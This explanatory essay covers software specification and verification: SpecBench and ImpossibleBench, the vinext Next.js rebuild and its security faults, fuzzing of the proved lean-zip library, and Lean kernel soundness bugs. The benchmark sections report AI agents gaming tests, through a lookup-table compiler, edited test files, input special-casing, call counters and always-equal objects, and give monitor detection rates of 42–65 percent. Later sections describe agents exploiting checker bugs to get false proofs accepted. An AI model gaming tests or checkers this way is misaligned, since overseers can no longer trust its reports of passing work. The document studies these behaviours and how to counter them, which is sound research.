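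Four programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A C "compiler" that looks up saved answers | 97% | 0% |
| A real C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| A SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built outside the benchmark | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A compiler is supposed to translate any valid program. In the first case, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and saved their output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the source code, finds the matching entry, and produces a program that prints the saved output, so it can't compile any program that isn't in the table.

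The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The outer loop chose the table instead because its rule was to prefer the version with the highest visible score. People chose that rule, so the agent was not the only cause of the result.

### Gaming or ordinary faults?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. That description fits the lookup table but fits the database much less well. In the database, the agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns exist. When a query grouped its rows by a column that came from a join, the grouping code couldn't find the column. The researchers say this was not deliberate. When they classified the programs, they found that deliberate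 exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

A program written without gaming the tests would also have a gap, because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose every feature of a database works on its own, but any two features have an 80 percent chance of working together. A query that uses three features involves three pairs, so its chance of success is about 0.8³, or 51 percent. The gap is then 49 points. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of features, from 45 pairs for 10 features to 4,950 for 100. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the larger gaps in larger programs.

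In the compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The visible tests cover features of valid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would therefore have a gap of about 20 points between its visible and held-out scores.

Claude's C Compiler comes close to this. Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and the compiler passes a standard collection of over 900 test programs, which check that valid programs produce the right output. On SpecBench, it handled more than 97 percent of the valid programs that combine features and failed about 50 held-out tests, almost all because it accepted invalid code. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking in a human-supervised project. A simpler description is that nobody had tested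 the compiler on invalid programs, although C requires compilers to report such errors.

A small gap can also be misleading. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as did some of the compilers that didn't work at all. A buyer would learn more from the held-out score.

The right remedy depends on why the database fails 65 percent of the harder tests. Hiding the tests helps if agents are gaming them, but if agents are making ordinary mistakes, it might help to show them more tests of features in combination. The second remedy had mixed results. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. (That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points.) On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely moved. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but other combinations were too difficult for the agents. Longer searches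 didn't reliably close the gap either.

The same question applies to speed in an earlier study by the same group, printed in the paper's appendix. Models optimised 43 small programs for graphics processors, and in 73.8 percent of the evaluations the program ran faster alone but didn't speed up the training of a model that used it. Some of these speedups were probably tricks, but others may have been real and hard to measure, because doubling the speed of a step that takes 1 percent of the training time saves only half a percent.

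### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this ambiguity by giving agents tests that no correct program can pass. They started from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench, which has short contest problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs from open-source projects. Then they had a model alter the tests in one of two ways:

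- A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected answer. The task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, and a test requires it to say that 7 is not prime.
- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different answer, so that f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

The researchers instructed the agents to follow the written description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes anyway has violated the specification, so the researchers call the share of passes the cheating rate. To confirm that the altered SWE-bench tests were impossible, they ran the original correct fixes against them and dropped every task where a fix still passed.

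GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting ones. Pass rates were much lower on short problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

The Claude models mostly edited the test files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs checked for the exact input in the test and returned the answer needed to pass. Others counted how often a function had been called and gave a different answer the second time, which passes two contradictory tests. A few returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

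A model that follows a test over the description may not be cheating, since the two disagree in ordinary projects too, and sometimes the test is right. A programmer who finds a vague bug report and a precise test might reasonably trust the test. The lower rate on conflicting tasks is some evidence that models do the same, since two tests that contradict each other can't both be trusted. But on the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the exact test, and a model that believed the test would have had no reason to limit its answer to one input.

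These results are compatible with the rarity of deliberate exploits in SpecBench, where an agent could pass every visible test without cheating. In ImpossibleBench, the agent had to either cheat or admit failure.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where the rate was 66 percent under looser instructions and 54 percent under strict ones. Letting the agent end the task by asking for a person to step in helped much more. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

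Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, because an agent can't write a special case for a test it has never seen. It also reduced honest performance on the original tasks, since agents learn from failed tests. Making the test files read-only lets agents read the tests but not edit them, which was Opus 4.1's main method of cheating. Agents can still write code that returns a special answer for a test's input. A team can combine the two approaches by making some tests read-only and hiding the rest. Having another model watch for cheating is less reliable, since monitors detected only 42 to 65 percent of the cases on SWE-bench.

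### Next.js in a week

These ideas were tested on a real product when Next.js was rebuilt. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, developed by the hosting company Vercel. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Vercel's competitor Cloudflare, directed a model to write a replacement called vinext. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner puts the cost at about $1,100 in model fees. A developer can keep a website's existing code and replace Next.js with vinext, so vinext is another implementation of the same interface.

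Faulkner chose Next.js partly because it was so well specified, with extensive documentation and thousands of tests. He copied some of the tests into his own project as "a specification we could verify against mechanically". He also built on Vite, an existing tool that handles much of the assembly of a website.

After a few hours of planning the architecture with Claude, Faulkner repeated one cycle over more than 800 sessions. He described a task, the model wrote the code and tests, and he merged the result if the tests passed. If they failed, the model got the error messages and tried again. The checks included over 1,700 unit tests, 380 tests in a real browser, and full type checking, and other agents reviewed the changes. Faulkner made the design decisions and often had to correct the model, but one commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) concluded from the schedule that no human had gone through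 the code.

The copied tests in this suite were more informative than the ones the model wrote, because only the copied tests drew on knowledge from outside the model. If the model's code gets Next.js's behavior wrong, the tests it writes may contain the same mistake, and the code will pass them.

Faulkner reported that vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js 16 interface. feedthejim, a Vercel engineer, replied that the figure came from a checklist of 52 features and counted partial support. On the 13,708 cases in Next.js's own suite, he reported pass rates of 13 percent in development mode, 20 percent in end-to-end tests and 10 percent in production mode. He works for a competitor, and some of those tests concern Vercel's own tools, which vinext was never meant to copy. Even with a generous allowance for both, the gap between 20 percent and 94 percent is large.

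Security researchers also examined vinext within days. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced that the company had found and reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Mohan Pedhapati and Harsh Jaiswal of the security company Hacktron report 45 findings from an automated scan they ran overnight. They dropped the less serious ones and a few false alarms, then validated the remaining 24 by hand. Many of the 24 share a cause, several are minor, and a few are bugs Vercel also found. The serious ones let visitors see other people's data or get past a login.

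### One visitor's login on another visitor's page

A web server handles many requests at once, working on one while another waits for the database. A page calls `cookies()` to identify the visitor. This function returns the small pieces of data that the visitor's browser sent, often including proof that the visitor has logged in.

The call has no argument to identify the request, so the framework must keep track of which one it is working on. JavaScript servers have a feature for this, called AsyncLocalStorage, which stores separate data for each request. It can be set up in two ways, and the model chose the simpler one, which isn't available on Cloudflare's servers. When the storage was empty, vinext used a single object that all requests shared. On Cloudflare's servers this happened every time, so two visitors could collide:

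1. Alice's request puts her cookies in the shared object and waits for the database.
2. Bob's request puts his cookies in the same object.
3. Alice's request continues, calls `cookies()` and gets Bob's.

Alice now sees Bob's account. All four of the findings that Hacktron rated critical involve state shared between requests in this way.

This is a race condition but not a data race, because the server runs only one piece of the JavaScript at a time. The tests missed it because they sent one request at a time. Type checking didn't catch it either. TypeScript can make a programmer handle empty storage, but it accepts a shared object of the right type as a way to do so.

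A test with two visitors would have caught the fault if it had held Alice's request at the pause until Bob's had begun. If vinext had stopped with an error whenever the storage was empty, even a single request on Cloudflare's servers would have revealed the problem. The most thorough solution would be an interface in which the page passes its request to `cookies()`, so that the framework doesn't have to infer which request is meant. But vinext was copying an interface, and every existing website calls `cookies()` without an argument.

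### A cache rule that nobody wrote down

Websites save answers they expect to need again. Suppose a profile page fetches the visitor's details from another server and keeps the answer for a minute. Every visitor's request goes to the same address and differs only in its headers, extra lines that include the visitor's login.

Vinext labelled each cached response with the request's URL, method and body, but not its headers. If Alice loaded her profile and Bob loaded his within the same minute, both requests had the same label, so Bob received Alice's details. A visitor who hadn't logged in would also receive them. Unlike the previous fault, this one doesn't depend on unlucky timing.

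Next.js avoids the problem by keeping the response out of the shared cache when a request carries login headers. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, this rule developed out of incidents on real websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Developers had come to depend on it without knowing it existed, as Hyrum's law would predict. A model working from the documentation could not have learned of it, though the Next.js code was public.

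The idea behind the rule was already in the general standard for web caches, which forbids a shared cache from reusing a response to a request with an Authorization header unless the response permits it. An experienced reader of the labelling code might well have asked where the login was.

Differential testing against Next.js would have found the fault without anyone knowing the rule, as long as two users in the test requested the same address one after the other. A contract could also exclude the fault with one clause requiring that a user's answer never depend on who asked before. That clause is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs.

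### Two readings of one address

Web addresses can't contain certain characters, so browsers replace those characters with codes, and servers decode them. If somebody encodes an address twice, decoding it once still leaves codes in it.

Next.js decodes each address once and passes the result to every part of the framework. Vinext had several entry points, and in some cases it decoded the address twice. Middleware ran between the two decodings. Website developers write this code to run before a page loads, often to redirect visitors to a login page if they request anything under "/admin" without having logged in.

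When an address was encoded twice, the middleware checked text that didn't begin with "/admin" and let the request through. The second decoding then turned the address into "/admin", and vinext served the protected page. Pedhapati and Jaiswal note that the code in each layer was correct by itself. Neither layer was responsible for ensuring that both used the same address, so a test of one layer couldn't find the fault.

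The vinext type checker saw only text in both places. A stricter design would have one type for a raw address and another for a decoded one:

decode: RawAddress → DecodedAddress

If the middleware and the page lookup both require a `DecodedAddress`, and `decode` accepts only a `RawAddress`, then code that decodes an address a second time doesn't compile. Property-based testing could also have caught the fault. The test would encode addresses a random number of times, request them without logging in, and check that no response contains a protected page.

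### The safety test that stayed behind

The last fault concerns the same middleware, which a developer using Next.js 16 writes as a function in a file called `proxy.ts`. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports that one part of vinext looked for the function under two names, but not under `proxy`, the name Next.js 16 uses. It found nothing and let every request through. This happened only in production, so a developer who tried the login check on a local machine would have seen it work.

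Sanglé-Ferrière's company, cubic, sells the scanning service that found the bug. He adds that the model couldn't have known about the new name because Next.js 16 came out after most models' training data ends. This can't be the whole explanation, since vinext did recognise the name in development, and Faulkner describes the model reading the Next.js code when it needed to.

Next.js stops with an error if the file doesn't contain a function it expects, and it has a test for this. If vinext had done the same, the wrong name would have caused a crash the first time the site ran in production, and the developer would have noticed. Instead, vinext "silently failed open", as southpolesteve, one of its developers, wrote in *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*.

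Nobody had copied that test because the team had listed the features that vinext implements and then looked for Next.js tests of each. Middleware already had some tests, so the team counted it as covered, and nobody opened the folder with the test for a missing function. southpolesteve proposed starting from Next.js's tests instead, going through every folder (over 365 in one part of the suite alone) and checking whether vinext behaves the same way. Tests of errors would come first, because a list of features is most likely to omit them and their absence is the most dangerous.

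Running the existing middleware tests on the production version would also have exposed the wrong name, if those tests used the new file. Type checking probably couldn't have, because vinext generated the faulty code while building a website.

### Was vinext unusually bad?

Cloudflare had labelled vinext experimental from the start. Faulkner wrote that it was less than a week old and had not handled real traffic at any significant scale, and that anyone considering it for production should be cautious. But in the same announcement, Faulkner also wrote that customers were already running it in production, and named a beta version of a US government website, CIO.gov.

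The developers fixed the faults quickly. Pedhapati and Jaiswal never got an acknowledgement of their reports, but they saw the fixes appear on GitHub. They say that "first versions written by humans are just as fragile", and that a first version is almost always an easy target in their audits. Nobody has tested this on Next.js, because the other teams that tried to rebuild it, including one at Cloudflare, gave up. For a fair comparison, the same auditors would have to examine a version written by hand. Without that, the 24 findings show that the test suite was a poor guide to security, but we can't tell whether people would have done better with it.

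The critics had commercial interests, since Hacktron and cubic sell security scans and Vercel competes with Cloudflare. Still, their reports quote the faulty lines of code, and the vinext project's own discussion confirms that the test was missing.

In May 2026, Vercel and the developers of React, the library that Next.js builds on, disclosed a batch of vulnerabilities in both projects. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* lists twelve. Three let attackers bypass middleware, and others let them plant false answers in a cache. Next.js still had the same kinds of fault that researchers had found in vinext, despite years of use and thousands of tests.

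Cloudflare said that the latest vinext release was not vulnerable to any of them. One reason was that vinext did less. It lacked one of the protocols involved and didn't offer certain internal addresses, so attacks that relied on them could not work. It also removed some internal headers from incoming requests. An implementation written from scratch loses the original's fixes, but it also avoids some of the original's bugs. Vinext could still have faults of its own.

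### Tests made from old mistakes

If a framework's protective rules come from past incidents, the records of those incidents are a good place to find them. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, calls such rules "scars" and advises anyone rewriting mature software to read every vulnerability report about the original, understand how each attack worked and turn it into a test. It also suggests comparing the two programs and checking whether each difference affects security. To show what happens otherwise, it cites url-parse, a small, human-written package for reading web addresses, intended as a lighter alternative to older ones. Researchers found six vulnerabilities in it in under two years, mostly in odd cases that the older packages already handled.

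This method would probably have prevented the double decoding, since attacks that exploit confusion about encoded addresses are familiar. But it works only if somebody recorded the incident. It might have missed the cache rule for logins if the developers had added that rule after a private complaint.

Tests have become more valuable as a result. InfoQ quotes a commenter who finds it paradoxical that the better a company documents and tests its software, the easier that software becomes to clone. Sanglé-Ferrière points out that SQLite's code is free to use, while its most thorough test suite requires a licence.

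Vercel has chosen to share its tests, at least with companies that host Next.js. In March 2026 it published the suite it uses for its own adapter, the code that fits Next.js to a particular hosting service. Another company's adapter can be officially verified only if it is open source and passes all the tests (Next.js, 2026). Using the suite as the specification is less risky here than it was for vinext, because an adapter runs the real Next.js, including its unwritten rules, and only the connection to the hosting service is new.

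Vinext has since become a product. *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* noted in July that some 20 weeks had passed since the announcement of a framework rebuilt in one week. By August, Cloudflare recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its servers, although its documentation still called it a beta and told developers to check existing sites for compatibility first. Cloudflare released version 1.0 on September 28, about seven and a half months after the first commit. Its article *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes vinext as production-ready and no longer an AI experiment, with broader compatibility and an automated testing pipeline.

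## If the code is proved to satisfy its specification, what can still fail?

A proved program can still fail in a way that its theorem doesn't cover, which means the specification has a gap. It can also fail because the proof relies on a false assumption about the trusted base, which includes the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. Tests of a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in early 2026 found one fault of each kind.

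### A compression library with a proof

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and an enormous number of programs include it. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable version of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved theorems about the code, without any special training in theorem proving. The result is called lean-zip.

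The main theorem is about a round trip. Take any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level. If you compress the data and then decompress the result, you get the original data back without an error:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The gigabyte limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression. The proof needed a bound on the number of steps, and this one was enough. A later version of the theorem, in a set of Lean slides, lets the caller choose the maximum output size and holds whenever the data fits within it.

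The round-trip theorem on its own would be easy to game, although De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy the theorem and compress nothing. lean-zip follows the published format and passes zlib's tests, so it isn't a fake of this kind, but the theorem doesn't require it to do either.

The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. It doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with damaged or malicious files, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

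### 105 million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan, who blogs as kirancodes, describes an attempt to break the library. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that Claude wouldn't discover that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the code with fuzzers, which run a program on many altered inputs and watch for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran in parallel for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

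Tools that detect memory errors found none in lean-zip's own code. The two faults Claude found both involve ZIP archives, which bundle compressed files together and record each file's size in a header.

lean-zip's archive reader believed the header. When a 156-byte archive claimed to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the reader requested that much memory and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program compares the claimed size with the real size of the archive first. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, so this fault was a missing specification.

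The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory and reads files for every compiled Lean program. To make an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then allocated 23 bytes and let the program read a file of almost any length into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Joshua Bloch's binary search had failed because of the same kind of overflow.

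Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so this fault was in the trusted base. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The April 14 release notes (Lean, 2026) describe the fix, which makes the program report that it is out of memory instead.

Both faults occurred because the archive reader passed the size given in the header to the runtime without checking it. A size of a few exabytes caused the crash, and a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes caused the overflow. If Claude had proved that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains, neither attack on lean-zip would have worked, although the runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs.

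The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but the round-trip theorem is only partly responsible. Lean requires either a proof or a check that a position lies inside an array before a program reads from it, so most memory errors are impossible in ordinary Lean code. Even the unproved archive reader had no memory errors of its own. A rewrite in another memory-safe language, with no proofs, might have done as well on this test. The theorem adds a guarantee that the library can't silently return the wrong data after a round trip, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes wouldn't detect.

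### Two earlier studies

Researchers had found the same pattern in verified software that people wrote. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which tests compilers by generating random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

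One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which processes the source code before the proved steps begin, but none in the proved optimisation steps. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (Lipton, 2019), the development version of CompCert was by early 2011 the only compiler for which Csmith couldn't find any wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

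One of CompCert's problems came from the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. The description set no limit on the size of a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits. CompCert could therefore satisfy its specification and still produce instructions that don't exist, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied more complicated software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages to stay consistent. The researchers read and tested the code of three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, and the rest were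 in the specifications and the verification tools.

One proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. The unproved code sent messages with a protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates, and a duplicate could leave the machines with inconsistent data. Waldo and colleagues described nearly the same problem with their remote queue.

The bugs clustered where verified code met unverified assumptions, so Fonseca and colleagues wrote a toolkit that tests only those places. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing those places and proving the rest seems sensible. In lean-zip, the archive reader's call to the runtime is such a place, and both faults involved that call.

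### When the checker accepts a false proof

Everyone who relies on a Lean proof also relies on Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step. The rest of Lean, and any model that helps write a proof, can make mistakes without causing the kernel to accept a false theorem. But a mistake in the kernel can make any theorem provable.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` placeholders and both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, accepted it.

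de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. When somebody defines a type that contains other types, the kernel sometimes builds a helper type for its own use. If the definition included an argument that none of the type's contents used, the helper type left it out, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's front end would have rejected the expression, so the disproof had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

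nanoda does check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug, and the invalid expression was one that it wrongly accepted. Its developer had fixed the bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so only an older copy failed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Openwall (2026) describes a demonstration that used the bug to prove 0 = 1 and quotes de Moura on the incident: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

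More bugs followed within weeks, many of them found by OpenAI's internal models. The release notes from Lean (2026) for August 21 describe several ways to prove a contradiction. The table sets them beside the Collatz bug:

| What was wrong | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel didn't check an unused argument | An older version did not |
| The kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | No |
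| The kernel remembered which expressions were equal and drew conclusions its own equality test didn't support | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed, corrupting the kernel's memory | Unaffected |

The bug in the third row came from a shortcut. If the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without checking. That is valid for equality but not for the kernel's equality test, which sometimes fails to identify equal expressions. The test's result could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made, and an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two false proofs.

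The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for big-integer arithmetic, because older versions gave wrong results in rare cases. Big-integer arithmetic was one of the counterexamples to Spolsky's law.

These bugs undermine only proofs that exploit them. Ordinary users would rarely write such a proof by accident, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might produce one, much as agents found ways to pass the tests in ImpossibleBench.

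### Is a second checker worth having?

After the Collatz affair, Paulson criticised Lean's whole design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can recheck. An older design, by Robin Milner, stores no proofs. It makes "theorem" an abstract type, and only the rules of logic can create values of that type. The rest of the program can store theorems and pass them around but can't forge one, much as code can't forge a capability.

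Paulson considers stored proofs a dead weight and argues that systems that use them put too much into the kernel. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

Evidence against Paulson's claim came two days later, when De Moura reported that a security model at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda also caught both false proofs that exploited the equality shortcut. These were deliberate attacks by people looking for bugs, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has saved anyone from an honest mistake. But deliberate attacks are the main worry when an agent writes the proof. A second checker helps a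 good deal against them, though the second row of the table shows that two checkers can miss the same problem.

By October Lean came with several more. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, is itself verified. Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It is also fast enough to use, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

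The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the verification is somewhat circular. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would have to pass both versions, and the same bug is unlikely to exist in both the Lean and Rust compilers.

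For verified programs such as lean-zip, the compiler matters even more than the kernel, because people run the compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case where the compiler and kernel disagreed. Under Lean's definition, extracting one byte of a text at an extremely large position returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Trail of Bits combined the two results into a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

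This false proof is easy to detect because it uses a feature that trusts the compiler, and Lean lists that as an extra axiom. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed only the three standard axioms, so their rule would reject it. But the rule doesn't help someone who runs a program containing the faulty operation. The program's proof could be valid and use only standard axioms, and the compiled program could still return the wrong text.

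### Proving every layer at once

If faults are concentrated where verified code meets unverified assumptions, one response is to verify the components those assumptions describe. Adam Chlipala's group at MIT has built two small systems this way. The first controls a lightbulb over the internet, and a single proof covers all its digital parts, from the program through the compiler to the processor. The second opens and closes the door of a Lego garage for anyone who holds a certain private key. It does more than the lightbulb controller, including running a cryptographic protocol, but its proof covers only the software.

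Adding layers seems to create a new problem, because each boundary between them needs its own specification. The compiler's proof needs a definition of the programming language, and the processor's proof needs a definition of its instructions. These definitions can be far longer than the program's specification. A language may take a book to define, while a small program's specification may fit on one page. A mistake anywhere in the language definition might make the proofs worthless.

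*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by one of the lightbulb's builders, describes a program that reads the 101st element of a 100-element list. Under the programmer's definition of the language, this returns a safe default value, but the compiler's definition makes it undefined behaviour, which lets the compiler remove safety checks that come later in the program. Both the program and the compiler can be proved correct under their own definitions, and the compiled program can still do anything.

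The essay's answer is that this can happen only if nobody joins the two proofs together. Let S be the specification of the program, L the definition of the language and M the definition of the machine. Verifying the program and the compiler takes two steps:

1. If the language behaves as L describes, the program satisfies S.
2. If the machine behaves as M describes, compiled programs behave as L describes.

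Together these give the final theorem:

If the machine behaves as M describes, the compiled program satisfies S.

L doesn't appear in the final theorem. It only connects the two steps of the proof, and the proof checker ensures that both steps use the same L. If L guarantees too much, such as a default value for the 101st element, the second step fails because the compiler doesn't provide it. If L guarantees too little, the first step fails because the program needs more than L provides. If both steps succeed, no mistake in L can make the final theorem false. Somebody who wants to know what the system does can therefore read S and M without reading L.

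For example, the proof of the binary search that overflowed in effect used an L with unlimited integers. The first step succeeds with this L, but the second step would have failed for 32-bit arithmetic and exposed the bug. A joint proof of lean-zip and the runtime would have failed in the same way on n + 24.

A recent dispute about a cryptographic library illustrates what can happen when a proof is skipped. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a mistake in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a standard encryption method, present since the file's first version in August 2024. The code's contracts referred to this specification, but a build setting made the verifier accept the relevant module without proof, so the mismatch went undetected. The project's status page listed the module as verified. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and the library's developers have published a response.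 If Symbolic Software's account is right, running the missing proof would have revealed the error.

The argument holds only if one proof checker checks all the steps. If a team verifies its program with one tool and its compiler with another, each tool has its own version of L, and a person has to confirm that the two agree. The trusted base still includes the specifications at the top and bottom and the proof checker itself, so the 2026 kernel bugs matter here too.

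Where the bottom specification sits depends on how far down the proof goes. The garage door's proof stops at the software, so its owner has to trust that the microcontroller carries out instructions as the proof assumes. The lightbulb's proof includes the processor, so a design error in the processor would have made the proof fail. The lightbulb's owner still has to trust a description of how circuits behave, but that is simpler than a description of a processor.

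### A key that leaks through a correct door

De Moura expects verified components to fit together just as well on a larger scale. If each one has a proof against a shared specification, he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". That holds for requirements on what each run of the system may do, the kind that L passes from one step to the next, but not automatically for secrecy.

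Suppose a version of the garage door is proved to open only after a message that proves knowledge of the private key, but its software takes slightly longer to respond when certain bits of the key are 1. An attacker who measures enough responses could work out the key, send a valid message and open the door. The theorem would still be true, because the door opened only for somebody who knew the key. Proving more layers against the same specification wouldn't help, because every layer could satisfy its specification and still leak the key through its timing.

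According to the essay on the lightbulb, if the final theorem holds, the middle specifications have no fatal flaws in the dimensions that the theorem tracks, but they "might in other dimensions". These other dimensions include time, memory use and electrical power.

Timing can be added to the top specification. De Moura gives the usual requirement for cryptographic code: no branch and no pattern of memory access may depend on the key. This is a hyperproperty, because it compares runs with different keys, and each layer has to preserve it separately. A compiler that preserves every result may still turn a constant-time calculation into a branch whose timing varies. The language definition therefore has to describe branches and memory accesses as well as results, and the compiler proof has to cover them.

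The definition of the machine also has to include more of what processors do. Processors often predict which way a branch will go and start work early, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that recover secrets from the traces this discarded work leaves in the processor's cache. Coopersmith (2026) recalled on a security mailing list that proofs about software gave no protection, because their models of processors left out some of what real processors did.

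This weakens the argument for verifying all layers together, but doesn't refute it. For any requirement in the top specification, a reader still has to trust only that specification and the description of the processor, not the layers in between. But each new kind of requirement makes both of them longer. A fairly simple description of the processor is enough to prove which messages open the door, but proving what an attacker can learn by measuring timing requires details of caches and speculative execution that the manufacturer may never have published.

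### Can a specification reach the physical world?

The lightbulb's proof also depends on the physical parts below the circuits, and no theorem about the controller would prevent those parts from failing. The follow-up essay *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* points out that the bulb's switch might start a fire when the controller turns it on, and that a saboteur could heat the processor with a hair dryer until some of its bits change.

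Proofs about circuits are useful anyway because engineers have made the circuits resemble the theory. A wire can carry any voltage in a range, but chip designers make voltages cluster near two extremes, which stand for 0 and 1. Cosmic rays still flip bits, but rarely enough that most programmers can ignore it. So a specification can describe part of the physical world fairly well if somebody has built that part to match it.

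The 2024 AI safety paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* goes much further and proposes that an AI system should act only after a verifier has proved that the action is safe. The proof would depend on a safety specification and on a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to the system's actions. In the terms used for the lightbulb, the safety specification is at the top and the world model is at the bottom.

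Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used property-based testing library, objects to this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification for software, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

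Other critics point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Critics also ask how anyone could know that a given machine matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

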